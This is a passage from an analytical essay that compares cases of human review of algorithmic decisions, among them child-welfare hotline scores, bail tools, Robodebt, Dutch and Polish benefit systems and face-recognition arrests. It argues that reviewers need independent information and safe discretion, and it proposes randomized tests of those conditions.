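Campaigners and researchers count at least 16 known wrongful arrests of this kind in the US. That number can't be turned into an error rate because nobody knows how many searches led to arrests, and a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union says police sometimes avoid recording that they used the software.

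### Which conditions go with useful correction

| System | What the person saw | What they could change | What they did | Result for those affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny hotline | Score, the call, full records | Whether to investigate; some closures needed approval | Departed from many wrong scores | Fewer families missed because of the fault |
| Colorado hotline | Score, allegation, family records | Whether to investigate | Chose different families, not more | 29% fewer injury visits |
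| Bail in a US city | Recommendation and the hearing | Release or detention | Mostly overrode badly; 10% did well | More mistakes than the algorithm for most judges |
| Dane County bail | PSA and the hearing | Signature or cash bail | Changed little | No measurable gain from the PSA |
| Robodebt | Averaged income | Little in practice | Let notices go out | 526,000 people received notices |
| Dutch childcare benefit | High-risk file without reasons | Approval, within harsh rules | Treated many parents as suspects | Debt for tens of thousands |
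| Polish job centres | Profile and an interview | The profile, on paper | Changed under 1% | Many excluded from programmes |
| US face recognition arrests | Match, sometimes contrary evidence | Whether to arrest or seek a warrant | Failed to corroborate | Jail, lost homes and jobs at risk |

In every success in the table, reviewers had independent information and discretion they could use without fear. The hotline staff had the allegation, which the Colorado score did not use and the Allegheny score could not replace. Robodebt's staff and the Dutch officials had little beyond the system's output. Allegheny's screeners needed approval for some closures and got it, while Polish clerks were afraid to act even though they needed no approval.

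Neither condition is sufficient, though, and the failures are firmer evidence for this than the successes are for any conclusion. Most of the bail judges had both and did worse than the algorithm. The officer in Reno made a mistake despite holding a driving licence. In the Joint Research Centre's hiring and lending experiment, professionals with full discretion and no extra evidence replaced the model's bias with their own. A reviewer also has to be good at the underlying judgement and needs a reason to look for evidence against the output.

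The form of the output may also affect how well review works. Both hotline tools produced a number about one part of the problem, so staff clearly still had to assess the rest. Robodebt produced a debt, the Polish system a category, and the face search a named suspect. Each of these resembles a finished decision, which the reviewer can only accept or object to.

Eight cases are too few to separate these explanations. Besides information and discretion, the two successes share a setting in American child protection hotlines, tools from the same lead developer, and staff who knew the work. Any of these could explain their success. The comparison is also skewed by how cases become known. Allegheny County let researchers study the fault in its tool, which De-Arteaga and colleagues call uncommon, and an agency that open may well manage its reviewers better than most. The failures became known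 through scandals and lawsuits, so the table omits review that failed or worked without attracting attention.

There is even less causal evidence. The Colorado and Dane County trials randomly varied whether staff saw a score, but nobody varied what else staff could see or how safe it was for them to disagree with the score. A county could test either cheaply. It could give half its teams the family's full records alongside the score and the other half only a summary, or require approval for overrides in some offices but not others, and then follow the children for a year.
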